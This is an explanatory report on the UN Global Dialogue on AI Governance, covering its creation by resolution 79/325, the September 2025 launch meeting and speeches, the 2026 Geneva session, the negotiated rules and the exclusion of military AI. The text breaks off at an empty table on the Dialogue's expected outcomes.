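# The United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance: its launch, rules and first year

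## What is the Global Dialogue, and why did the UN create it?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly United Nations meeting on how the world should govern civilian artificial intelligence. It is open to all 193 UN member states, and companies, scientists and civil society groups also take part. The General Assembly, the UN body in which every member state has a seat, created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts who report to the Dialogue each year. Neither covers military AI. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make law, so any effect it has depends on what governments and companies choose to do afterwards.

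The President of the General Assembly chaired a three-hour meeting in New York on 25 September 2025 to launch the Global Dialogue, according to the concept note, the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025). The first full session followed in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. News reports understandably describe both events as a launch, since the UN's own web page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, calls Geneva the "inaugural" Dialogue. In resolution 79/325, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), states agreed to hold an informal meeting "to launch the Dialogue" in 2025, and then the Dialogue itself in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The New York session, set for 3–4 May 2027, is therefore the second Dialogue.

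### How the General Assembly decides

Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Most decisions need a simple majority, but recommendations on peace and security, budgets and a few other matters need two thirds, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. Roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, without a vote, according to the United Nations' student guide *How Decisions are Made at the UN*.

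At the UN, a text is adopted by consensus when no state asks for a vote. One government can prevent consensus by insisting on a vote, even if the other 192 agree on the text. But a government that dislikes a paragraph can state its reservations and still let the whole text through, so consensus is much weaker than unanimity.

The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a companion guide, traces the habit of deciding by consensus partly to developing countries, which were unhappy with constant voting in the UN's early decades, and partly to large powers that dislike voting because their vote counts no more than the smallest state's. Consensus also gives every delegation something close to a veto, which many use to extract concessions. But a delegation that holds out too long may provoke the vote it was threatening, lose it, and lose the concessions the majority had already made.

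None of this produces law, because under Article 10 of the UN Charter the General Assembly makes recommendations, which member states have no legal duty to follow. Only Security Council resolutions can bind them. An Assembly text therefore gets its weight mainly from wide agreement, since governments are more likely to act on a text they accepted than on one a majority passed over their objections. The Assembly has more control over the UN itself, where it approves the budget and can create new bodies. It could therefore create a panel and an annual meeting by its own decision, but it could not oblige any government to change its AI rules because of them.

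### The forums that existed already

Governments already had several places to discuss AI when the UN took up the subject. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, issued AI Principles in 2019 that non-members may also adopt. It now works with the Global Partnership on AI, which has 46 member countries plus the European Union and a pool of more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's submission to the Dialogue. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), runs the Hiroshima AI Process. This has mainly produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI and a reporting scheme built with the OECD. The scheme received 25 reports in its first round in 2025. The G20, which adds large emerging economies such as China, India and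 Brazil, endorsed its own AI principles in 2019. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, drafted a convention on AI between 2022 and 2024, and several non-European states took part.

Countries have also met at AI summits at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. More countries now take part. More than 100 sent representatives to New Delhi, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). The United States and China both endorsed the summit's nonbinding closing declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

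What no forum on this list offered was a seat for every country as of right. That was the opening the UN saw.

### The count of 118 countries

In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how AI should be governed internationally. The United Nations chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. They served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments or employers. They published an interim report that December and their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The final report described three gaps: many countries had no part in the existing forums; the forums did not coordinate with one another, and neither did the UN's own agencies; and commitments too rarely turned into action.

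The first gap came with a number that UN officials have repeated ever since. The Advisory Body took seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which governments had endorsed each:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
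- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

Seven countries were party to all of them, another 68 to at least one, and 118 to none. Those 118 were spread very unevenly across the UN's regional groups.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others (includes the US, Canada and Australia) | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
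| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

The finding that only seven countries took part in all seven initiatives follows from the choice of sample. One of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have taken part in all of them, and the seven countries that did are exactly the G7 members.

The figure of 118 is more reliable, but it omits a lot. The Advisory Body excluded UN texts, including the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. It also excluded two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, the first of which every member state had joined in adopting. It left out regional schemes and did not count membership of the European Union or the African Union as participation. The figure also does not distinguish countries that were shut out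 from countries that never applied. The Advisory Body noted that the OECD principles, the Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe convention are all open to outsiders, though it doubted that this would widen participation fast enough. The figure is also a crude measure of influence, because it treats a government that endorsed finished principles the same as one that helped to write them.

The figure of 118 countries is also out of date. The Advisory Body warned that its analysis of the landscape would probably age within months, but the UN's concept note for the September 2025 launch still used the figure in the present tense. Five months later, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration when the summit there closed, Fortune reported. Three more countries joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi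 Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) put the endorsers at 89 countries plus the EU. Only 75 countries had been party to any of the seven initiatives the Advisory Body counted, so at least 14 of the 118 must have endorsed the declaration, and probably more. The list of endorsers published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade includes Bhutan, Fiji, the Gambia and Nepal.

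The figure of 118 countries is best read as a snapshot from mid-2024 of who had put their names to seven particular texts. The regional differences are still meaningful. At that date, every Western country had joined at least one of these efforts, and nearly nine in ten African countries had joined none.

The absence of these 118 countries supports the fairness argument for a UN forum quite well, but it is weaker evidence for the effectiveness argument. On fairness, the Advisory Body argued that people who will live with a technology should have a say in its rules, and that agendas set without them tend to skip their concerns, such as access to computing power. On effectiveness, it argued that rules covering only some countries invite others to compete by lowering standards, and that any future "red line" on AI would hold only with worldwide support and monitoring. But the same report says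 that the most advanced systems keep getting more expensive to build, and that leading AI companies often have more influence over how people use their products than most states acting alone. An agreement among the handful of governments that host those companies could reach most developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) without any of the 118. It would do less about older and cheaper systems as they spread, and the countries left out would have no particular reason to regard the agreement as theirs.

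The Advisory Body called it understandable that governments had worked in small groups at an early stage, while they were still experimenting. The OECD, which works within the established forums, sees a more modest role for the UN. In its submission, it said the Dialogue's value lay in "broadening existing policy deliberations to a wider global audience", and it asked several times that the Dialogue avoid duplicating work already under way. The two bodies want somewhat different forums, because the Advisory Body also wanted more countries to have a say in the rules.

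### From a proposal to a resolution

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. The first was to create an international scientific panel, and the second was to hold a policy dialogue on AI governance twice a year, alongside existing UN events. The Advisory Body wanted governments to use the dialogue to share good practice, make their rules more compatible, discuss the panel's reports and voluntarily tell one another about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The other five recommendations were to create an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for AI training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

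It did not propose an agency with powers to inspect or enforce. Some of the organisations it consulted had asked for a body with "muscle and teeth", but the overall feedback was that such powers would need treaties first and that nobody had yet made the case for them. The members left the question open, to be revisited if the risks became more acute.

Three days after the report came out, on 22 September 2024, world leaders in New York adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on development, security and reform of the UN. Its annex contains the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among member states on digital cooperation. The last of the Compact's five objectives concerns AI. Under it, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* commits governments to establish the Panel and to "Initiate, within the United Nations, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance", with governments and "all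 relevant stakeholders" taking part, on the margins of existing UN meetings. Three days was too short to rewrite a negotiated text, so the Advisory Body presumably influenced it earlier, through its interim report and regular briefings of member states. The Compact took up its other proposals less fully. For instance, instead of creating the global fund, it asked the Secretary-General to look into voluntary financing.

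The General Assembly officially adopted the Pact by consensus, despite Russia's objections. Russia had proposed a last-minute amendment to bar the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on it. *Vote by UN General Assembly on motion for no action* (Ultes, 2024) records 143 states in favour of Congo's motion and 7 against, and the Russian state news agency TASS counted 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote. Russia's deputy foreign minister announced that his country, a permanent member of the Security Council, was distancing itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact. The Dialogue promised in the agreement still went ahead.

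The Compact left open nearly everything about the new forum, including how often it would meet, for how long, on what subjects and with what result. It asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to settle the terms with member states. Spain and Costa Rica filled these roles. Talks began in January 2025 and had produced a fourth revised draft by 17 July, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

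The General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 26 August. The forum it created was more limited than the one the Advisory Body had proposed. It would meet once a year instead of twice, for at most two days, and the sharing of AI incidents was no longer listed among its topics for discussion.

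## What happened at the launch on 25 September 2025?

Delegates met to launch the Global Dialogue on 25 September 2025, a month after the General Assembly created it in resolution 79/325. The meeting took place in the Trusteeship Council Chamber at UN headquarters in New York, during the week each year when heads of state and government come to address the Assembly. Annalena Baerbock, a former German foreign minister who was then President of the General Assembly, chaired it from 3 to 6 p.m. It consisted of speeches because it was an informal meeting, and under UN practice delegates do not take formal decisions at informal meetings.

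### The programme and the speakers

The United Nations concept note set out a 45-minute opening, a plenary of just over two hours and a ten-minute close. It listed seven speakers for the opening: Baerbock, Secretary-General António Guterres, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez of Spain, Foreign Minister Arnoldo André Tinoco of Costa Rica, Prime Minister Tshering Tobgay of Bhutan, Minister of State Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu of China. Spain and Costa Rica were included because they had led the negotiations on the resolution. The organisers wanted the last three speakers to give concrete examples of how AI could help economies grow in the Global South, a loose name for developing countries.

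Almost everyone on the list spoke. The UN's video record, UNifeed's *UNGA80 / AI GOVERNANCE GLOBAL DIALOGUE* (2025), shows Baerbock, Guterres, Sánchez and André Tinoco at the meeting. Ma also spoke, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). The one change was the Emirati speaker, Thani Al Zeyoudi, the minister of foreign trade, who appeared alongside Tobgay, according to Al Jundi's *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance during landmark launch*. They presented a joint project called AI for Development, which Al Zeyoudi said had already produced solutions in fields from agriculture to finance. The Emirati account gives no figures for the project's results.

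In the plenary, the organisers allowed three minutes for a single delegation and five for anyone speaking for a group of states, after which the microphone would cut off automatically. They planned to mix speakers from outside government in among the states, choosing them from people who had registered in advance and asked to speak. The 125 minutes had room for about 40 three-minute statements, so at most about a fifth of the 193 member states could have spoken for themselves. Group statements represented many of the others, since the European Union spoke for 27 states and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, for more than 130.

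The interpreters needed speakers to keep to about 100 to 120 words a minute, which left a single delegation with roughly 350 words. Nobody can set out a detailed policy in that space. The organisers nevertheless gave speakers four large questions:

1. What risks, challenges and opportunities does the present course of AI create at the international level?
2. Which international arrangements could speed up innovation while closing the gaps between countries and protecting human rights?
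3. How can international cooperation keep up with rapid changes in AI technology and the AI industry?
4. How can governments with little AI expertise best draw on scientists, companies and civil society?

Most of the governments that published their statements answered these questions only loosely. They welcomed the Dialogue, named one or two priorities and described what they were already doing.

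### Guterres's speech

In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, Guterres described a worldwide system for AI with three pillars: policy, science and capacity. The Dialogue was the policy pillar and the Panel was the science pillar. He called the Panel an "early-warning system and evidence engine" whose assessments would inform the Dialogue. Capacity meant narrowing the gap between countries in computing power, data, research, training and safety standards, and he said he would soon begin consultations on a global fund to do this.

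The best-known sentence of the speech comes from the part on policy, just after he had praised the negotiators and member states for their spirit of compromise. AI was already transforming the world, he said, so what remained open was whether "we will govern this transformation together – or let it govern us". He then went straight on to the goals of the Dialogue, of which he gave three:

- to help make AI systems safe and worthy of trust, with international law, human rights and proper oversight as the basis
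- to promote interoperability (the ability of different countries' AI rules to work together without being identical), which he linked to lower barriers and more economic cooperation
- to encourage open innovation that everyone can use, including shared resources and open-source tools, meaning software that anyone may inspect, use and change

The sentence works well as a call for joint action, but it offers only two possibilities and omits the one that best described 2025, when governments were already governing AI separately or in small groups. The following July, ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN agency for digital technologies, acknowledged that governance was already happening, "but unevenly", through national regulations, technical standards, procurement frameworks and bilateral agreements. The case for the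 Dialogue depends on whether governing together would work better than these existing arrangements.

Two of his other claims also need qualification. He said that every country would for the first time have "a seat at the table of AI", but every member state had already been free to help negotiate the Global Digital Compact, which he had described at the start of the same speech as the first universal agreement on AI governance. The new element in 2025 was a regular meeting devoted to the subject. He also called the Dialogue "the world's principal venue for collective focus" on AI, and a little later said that it would complement the work of the OECD, the G7 and regional organisations. The second description was much closer to what the resolution provided for.

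Confusion about the Dialogue's purpose began before the launch. A UN News preview, which appeared in Global Issues as *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025), listed sharing "significant AI incidents" as one of the Dialogue's purposes. States had already dropped incident sharing from the resolution's list of topics, and Guterres did not include it among his three goals.

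### How the sentence changed in Geneva

Guterres used the line again, with a different verb, when he opened the Geneva session on 6 July 2026. He asked whether "we will shape this transformation together — or let it shape us" and said the Dialogue was now the answer (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He also said every country now had the seat at the table that he had promised in New York.

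Publicity for the session still used the older verb. In its press release of the same day, ITU quoted Guterres as asking whether we will "govern it together – or let it govern us". That wording does not appear in the UN's text of his speech, and the rest of the quotation combines phrases from the beginning and end of the speech, so a press officer probably condensed it from a draft. AFICTA's *UN AI Dialogue launched to shape inclusive global governance of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an African technology industry alliance, used the original New York sentence to promote the Geneva session. Reporters in the room heard the new sentence, which L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) quoted. Any "govern us" version dated 2026 is therefore a reuse or a paraphrase of what he said in September 2025.

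The change from "govern" to "shape" matters little. "Shape" is softer and commits governments to less, but Guterres also said in Geneva that AI "must be governed". He asked there for common baselines for frontier systems, which he had not done in New York.

### Baerbock's three challenges

Baerbock spoke first, after a short film about AI. She said the Dialogue was meant to give every country, large or small, a voice in shaping the technology. She then set out three challenges (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*).

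She began by saying that a handful of companies control nearly half of global research and only a few countries host the data centres that run AI, which leaves most of the world on the sidelines. She proposed building capacity everywhere and giving all countries a place at the table. These are different remedies, because a seat in a UN meeting lets a government speak about who owns the data centres without changing their ownership.

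On governance, she argued that AI was moving too fast for existing rules, and that new ones had to be both "fast enough and fair enough". The Dialogue did more to meet the demand for fairness than the one for speed, since its first full session was still nine months away and it would then meet once a year.

Her last challenge was sustainability, because without clean power AI's energy demand could worsen the climate crisis. Sánchez picked up her point, but Guterres did not mention energy in his speech that afternoon, and none of the four guiding questions covered it. By the following summer Guterres had taken up the subject and was asking AI companies to disclose their use of carbon, water and land.

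Baerbock also said more than Guterres about harms that people already experience, such as biased hiring and fake videos. She said that 99% of the people targeted in deepfake pornography are women. On AI's benefits, she cited experts who believe it could speed up progress on nearly 80% of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and described UN tools that use AI to track hunger and warn of crises. She did not name the research behind either percentage.

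### What governments wanted from the new forum

The governments that spoke all welcomed the Dialogue but differed on how large a role the UN should have. Sánchez said that AI is "unstoppable but cannot be ungovernable", as translated in his office's summary, *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (La Moncloa, 2025). He made the most ambitious comparison, likening the moment to 1957, when the UN promoted the International Atomic Energy Agency. He went on to say that no country had used nuclear weapons against another since then, according to the Spanish transcript, *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el evento Diálogo Global* (Sánchez, 2025).

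This comparison is weak. No country had used nuclear weapons in the twelve years before the agency existed either, so the record since 1957 cannot show what the agency achieved. The agency also inspects nuclear sites, while the Dialogue has no inspectors and no rules for them to check. Sánchez listed autonomous weapons among the risks of AI, but the Dialogue covers only civilian uses.

China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, set out five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and a focus on real actions. Under the second, he objected to "overstretching of the national security concept" and to AI as an instrument of hegemony, presumably referring to American limits on advanced chip exports. He also promoted the World Artificial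 Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a separate body China had proposed that July. He hoped that it and the Dialogue would reinforce each other, but did not explain how they would divide the work.

The European Union (2025), represented by Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, spoke more cautiously, calling the UN "an appropriate forum". Braže asked that all relevant UN agencies be involved so that they would not duplicate one another's work. Japan's *Statement by H.E. Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi, Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs* (Akahori, 2025) presented the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had launched, as the foundation for its contribution at the UN. The United States had opposed the UN effort at a Security Council debate the day before, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

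Governments also differed over what the Dialogue should produce. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (2025) and China, asked for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" that met the needs of developing countries, and named capacity-building, affordable financing, technology transfer and fair access to data. Braże, on behalf of the EU, looked forward to "tailored exchanges" that would bring progress year after year. A two-day meeting can easily host exchanges, but the Group's list would require richer countries to provide money and technology.

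At the launch, those countries mostly offered training and advice. Akahori said Japan would support capacity-building for 30,000 AI professionals in Africa. Teo (2025), in *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, announced the Singapore Digital Gateway, a way for other countries to use Singapore's frameworks, playbooks and public digital tools. Ma cited training programmes China had already run. Of these governments, only Spain named a sum, a voluntary contribution of €3 million to carry out the proposals. Sánchez also offered to host the Panel's first meeting and said Valencia would house a UN "AI for Humanity Lab".

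Speakers also differed over rights. Braže called for an approach based on human rights, and Sánchez warned of mass surveillance and threats to privacy. Sánchez also said that a technology this powerful must not be left to private interests or authoritarian regimes, a line that his office left out of its English summary. Neither Ma nor Iraq's statement for the Group of 77 mentioned human rights. Ma said instead that all countries have a right to develop AI. The Chinese speaker used the phrase "people-centred" and the European speaker used "human-centric". Delegates can use such phrases for either view, so agreeing on them settles very little.

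India's speaker, the top civil servant in its technology ministry, called for meaningful participation by the Global South and underrepresented communities, according to Informatics' *India Highlights Inclusive Approach to AI Governance at UN Headquarters* (2025). That source wrongly dates the meeting to 27 September. Teo praised the Dialogue for including people from outside government and said more than 300 experts had contributed to Singapore's AI strategy.

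Those outside speakers received much less coverage. The only one named in the programme was Joon Baek of Youth for Privacy, whom the organisers had chosen to give the closing summary. CADE's *UN launches Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reported that civil society representatives joined governments in asking for inclusive and adaptable rules, and that a youth delegate ended the meeting by stressing how directly the decisions would affect younger generations. This is too little evidence to judge whether companies and campaigners wanted the same things from the Dialogue as governments did.

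### What the meeting did

The launch opened the Dialogue, as the resolution required, and Guterres used it to announce the call for candidates for the Panel. Scientists and other experts from any region or discipline could apply until 31 October, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025). Braže immediately urged the UN to choose people from law, ethics and the social sciences as well as AI specialists.

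Delegates did not negotiate or adopt anything. The Assembly had already set the terms of both bodies in August, and the programme did not include a declaration or a vote. Governments could therefore praise the Dialogue that afternoon without agreeing on its purpose. The format also did not require the Group of 77 to explain how it would get the financing it wanted, or wealthier countries to refuse to provide it.

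## What do its rules allow the Dialogue to do?

Under resolution 79/325, the Dialogue can hold a discussion of up to two days each year, and its Co-Chairs can summarize it. The rules fill nine short paragraphs (4 to 12), some of which also cover the Panel. States negotiated them for eight months, and much of the argument was about powers the Dialogue did not get.

### Purpose and subjects

Paragraph 4 makes the Dialogue a platform where governments and stakeholders can talk about international cooperation, exchange good practice and hold open discussions on AI governance. The UN General Assembly attached two aims to these discussions: helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, and closing digital divides between and within countries. It then listed seven subjects:

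- (a) safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- (b) gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills
- (c) AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural and linguistic effects, and its technical implications
- (d) whether different approaches to governance are interoperable and compatible
- (e) human rights
- (f) transparency, accountability and robust human oversight, in line with international law
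- (g) open-source software, open data and open AI models

The word "including" comes before the list, so the Co-Chairs can add other civilian subjects. The list does not name frontier AI, which delegates can still discuss under (a), or AI's use of energy, which Baerbock had raised at the launch.

The development aim was less prominent at first. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), an outline from February, listed support for the Development Goals as one function among several, alongside human rights and interoperability. In March the Group of 77 asked for both new bodies to keep their focus on sustainable development, and by June the goals had become the purpose of the whole forum. On a strict reading, delegates should therefore discuss even AI safety for what it contributes to development, although the goals are so broad that this rules out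 very little.

A change in the draft's wording that June probably mattered more. In the first revision, dated 15 May, the Dialogue's tasks included promoting international cooperation, strengthening safe AI systems and fostering interoperability, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The next draft made these subjects for discussion instead. A session can therefore do everything paragraph 4 requires without making any two countries' rules more compatible. The UN press release *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* said the Dialogue would provide "consensus-building", but paragraph 4 does not include that task.

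### Two days beside another conference

The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN conference. Each session has a plenary for governments and stakeholders with a segment for senior politicians, a presentation of the Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions. The General Assembly chose the conferences for the first two sessions. The first, in 2026, was the AI for Good Global Summit, which ITU held in the same Geneva conference centre from 7 to 10 July, starting on the Dialogue's second day. The second, in 2027, will be a New York forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals. The resolution does not specify a conference for later years.

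Meeting next to another conference saves money and brings in people who would have travelled anyway. The time limit is a bigger constraint. Two ordinary UN meeting days provide about twelve hours. If all 193 member states spoke for three minutes each, the limit for single delegations at the launch, their statements would take almost ten of those hours. Organisers must either restrict the speeches or hold other discussions at the same time, which small delegations would struggle to cover.

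According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the first full draft, from March 2025, scheduled the first Dialogue for New York that September, with a segment for heads of state and government. The negotiators later moved the Dialogue to Geneva in 2026 and replaced the September session with the three-hour launch meeting.

### The Co-Chairs

Under paragraph 7, the President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each session, one from a developing and one from a developed country. They identify the main topics and draft a summary afterwards. Choosing the topics gives them influence, because the list of subjects is long and the session is short.

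The first co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, grouped the subjects into thematic clusters and chose people to lead them, a role that the resolution does not mention. For the clusters on AI divides, safety and human rights, they paired a government minister with someone from outside government, according to the United Nations' *Co-chairs' letter* (2026). Costa Rica's technology minister, for instance, led the cluster on safety and interoperability with Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and campaigners.

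The Co-Chairs can also write the summary as they see fit. The May 2025 draft would have required them to consult member states and stakeholders on it, but the final resolution does not. No government can therefore block a sentence in the summary, though any government can disown one. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) described the Geneva summary as capturing "emerging areas of convergence". These are areas where the two ambassadors serving as Co-Chairs saw agreement, and states have not adopted them.

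Paragraph 8 also gives the second pair of Co-Chairs the task of holding consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance.

### Staff and money

The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide "appropriate Secretariat support" for the Dialogue and the Panel "within existing resources and mandates", meaning with the staff and money the UN already had. Early drafts named three bodies to provide this support: ITU, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The co-facilitators removed the names in June 2025, which CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) interpreted as a way to give the Secretary-General more flexibility. The change made little practical difference. At the Geneva session, the Group of 77 thanked a joint secretariat led by UNESCO and ITU, with support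 from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Secretary-General's own staff.

Just before the adoption, a Secretariat official gave the Assembly a partial cost estimate, recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting. Some of the new activities would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026. These figures excluded travel, which the official expected donors to cover. They also excluded other activities, including parts of the annual sessions, because nobody yet knew their format. The official added that the work would depend on the UN having enough cash, including from voluntary contributions. The British delegate called it regrettable that states could not see the full cost of what they were adopting.

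Paragraph 11 encourages governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to contribute voluntarily, for example by paying for people from developing countries to travel. Donors' contributions must be "made public in the interest of full transparency". Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, argued that the UN also needs clear criteria for vetting outside money, because technology companies could turn sponsorship into political influence. (Manger works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry but wrote in a personal capacity.)

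Their concern is reasonable, since disclosure is the only safeguard in the paragraph. The paragraph doesn't limit the size of a gift, set a deadline for disclosing it or restrict who may give. An AI company could pay for part of a forum that discusses its products, as long as the payment was made public. The resolution's stricter rules on conflicts of interest apply only to candidates for the Panel.

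Encouraging funding for travel does not guarantee that anyone will provide it. In April 2026, three months before the Geneva session, the Group of 77 was still stressing the need for travel support.

### Powers the Dialogue does not have

The Dialogue cannot make rules. The resolution contains no procedure for adopting decisions at a session, and it provided only for a Co-Chairs' summary of the first session, not a negotiated outcome.

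Nobody monitors what happens after the Dialogue meets. Governments do not have to report on their AI policies or explain why they ignored a suggestion. The nearest thing to follow-up is paragraph 9, which encourages UN agencies to "take into consideration" the contributions of the Dialogue and the Panel in their work on capacity-building, but leaves each agency to decide how much weight to give them.

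Companies have no duties either. They do not have to attend, answer questions or disclose anything about their systems. The phrase "private sector" appears only once in the resolution, in the list of possible donors.

These limits apply to the Dialogue's authority, so participants can still choose to do more. For example, the text does not prohibit a group of governments or companies from using a session to announce commitments to one another.

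According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a new Secretary-General cannot abolish the Dialogue alone, because the General Assembly created it, but it could lose priority. That could happen quite easily, since the Secretary-General arranges its staff. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that begins in September 2027.

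### How states negotiated the text

The co-facilitators were the two countries' UN ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain. They held five rounds of talks with states on the March draft between 1 April and 12 May 2025, and three more on the first revision that month, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). A much shorter second revision followed on 4 June. In *Letter from the co-facilitators*, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) wrote that they had drawn on states' edits and on "bridging proposals" for points where states disagreed.

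Kenya negotiated for the Group of 77 and China. In *Kenya leads Global South to historic UN Consensus on AI Governance*, Wanja credited that role with turning division into consensus. The bloc rejected the second revision and wanted more help for developing countries, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a 17 June report by Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that followed the talks. A third revision came out a week later.

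On 17 July, in a later *Letter from the co-facilitators*, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) tried to finalise the text by circulating a fourth revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. The deadline was 1 p.m. the next day. At least one delegation presumably objected, because there was a fifth revision, dated 1 August. *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the UN's list of documents, includes it.

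The published drafts do not show who asked for each change. Comments by states before and after the talks give a fairly good idea for some changes and almost none for others.

### The exclusion of military AI

The February outline did not mention military AI. Later drafts first mentioned it in the preamble, the introductory part of a resolution, and the wording became stricter in two steps.

The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the Dialogue's parent agreement. Read literally, the phrase did not limit the Dialogue itself, so a delegate who wanted to discuss military AI there could have argued that it was only background.

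The UN General Assembly draft of 24 June closed most of that gap by stating that the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain and "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. But this wording described the resolution, not the meetings that would follow from it, and a focus on non-military AI would not by itself prevent participants from discussing military uses there.

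The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July closed both openings. It replaced "focuses on" with "limited to" and applied the limit to the resolution "as well as the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". States kept this wording almost unchanged in the final text. In six weeks, a description of an earlier agreement had become a restriction on what the Panel's 40 scientists may report and what delegates may put on the Dialogue's agenda.

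It is not clear who pressed for the exclusion of military questions. Russia is the most likely candidate, because it was the only country to stress the exclusion when the Assembly adopted the resolution. Its delegate said that other bodies were already dealing with the main military questions, especially the group of government experts on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In a submission to the UN, Russia called that group "the optimal forum" and noted that it decides by consensus, which lets any one member hold up a decision. But Russia's emphasis on the exclusion in August does not prove that it wrote the wording in July, and other military powers had similar reasons to want it.

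The exclusion depends on what people use a system for, so the Dialogue can cover some uses of a model but not others. Delegates may discuss whether a general-purpose model is reliable, but not whether an army should rely on it to choose targets. Global Partners Digital objected, when the wording was still at its mildest, that the limit could leave out many "dual-use" systems (those with both civilian and military uses), even where they affect human rights. The final text does not define "military purposes" or specify who decides disputed cases. On an ordinary reading, police use of facial recognition seems to be within the Dialogue's remit, while the work of intelligence agencies is harder to place. In practice the Co-Chairs will probably decide, because they choose the topics.

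Governments have other places to discuss military AI. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict, talks on autonomous weapons had expanded from Geneva to New York, the Secretary-General had published a first report on military AI, and the General Assembly had agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026. SIPRI found that many of these conversations were still exploratory.

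### What the Dialogue should produce

Paragraph 8 changed even more than the military clause. It concerns the result that governments should reach by the Compact's review, which was different in each draft.

| Draft | Date (2025) | What governments would produce |
|---|---|---|
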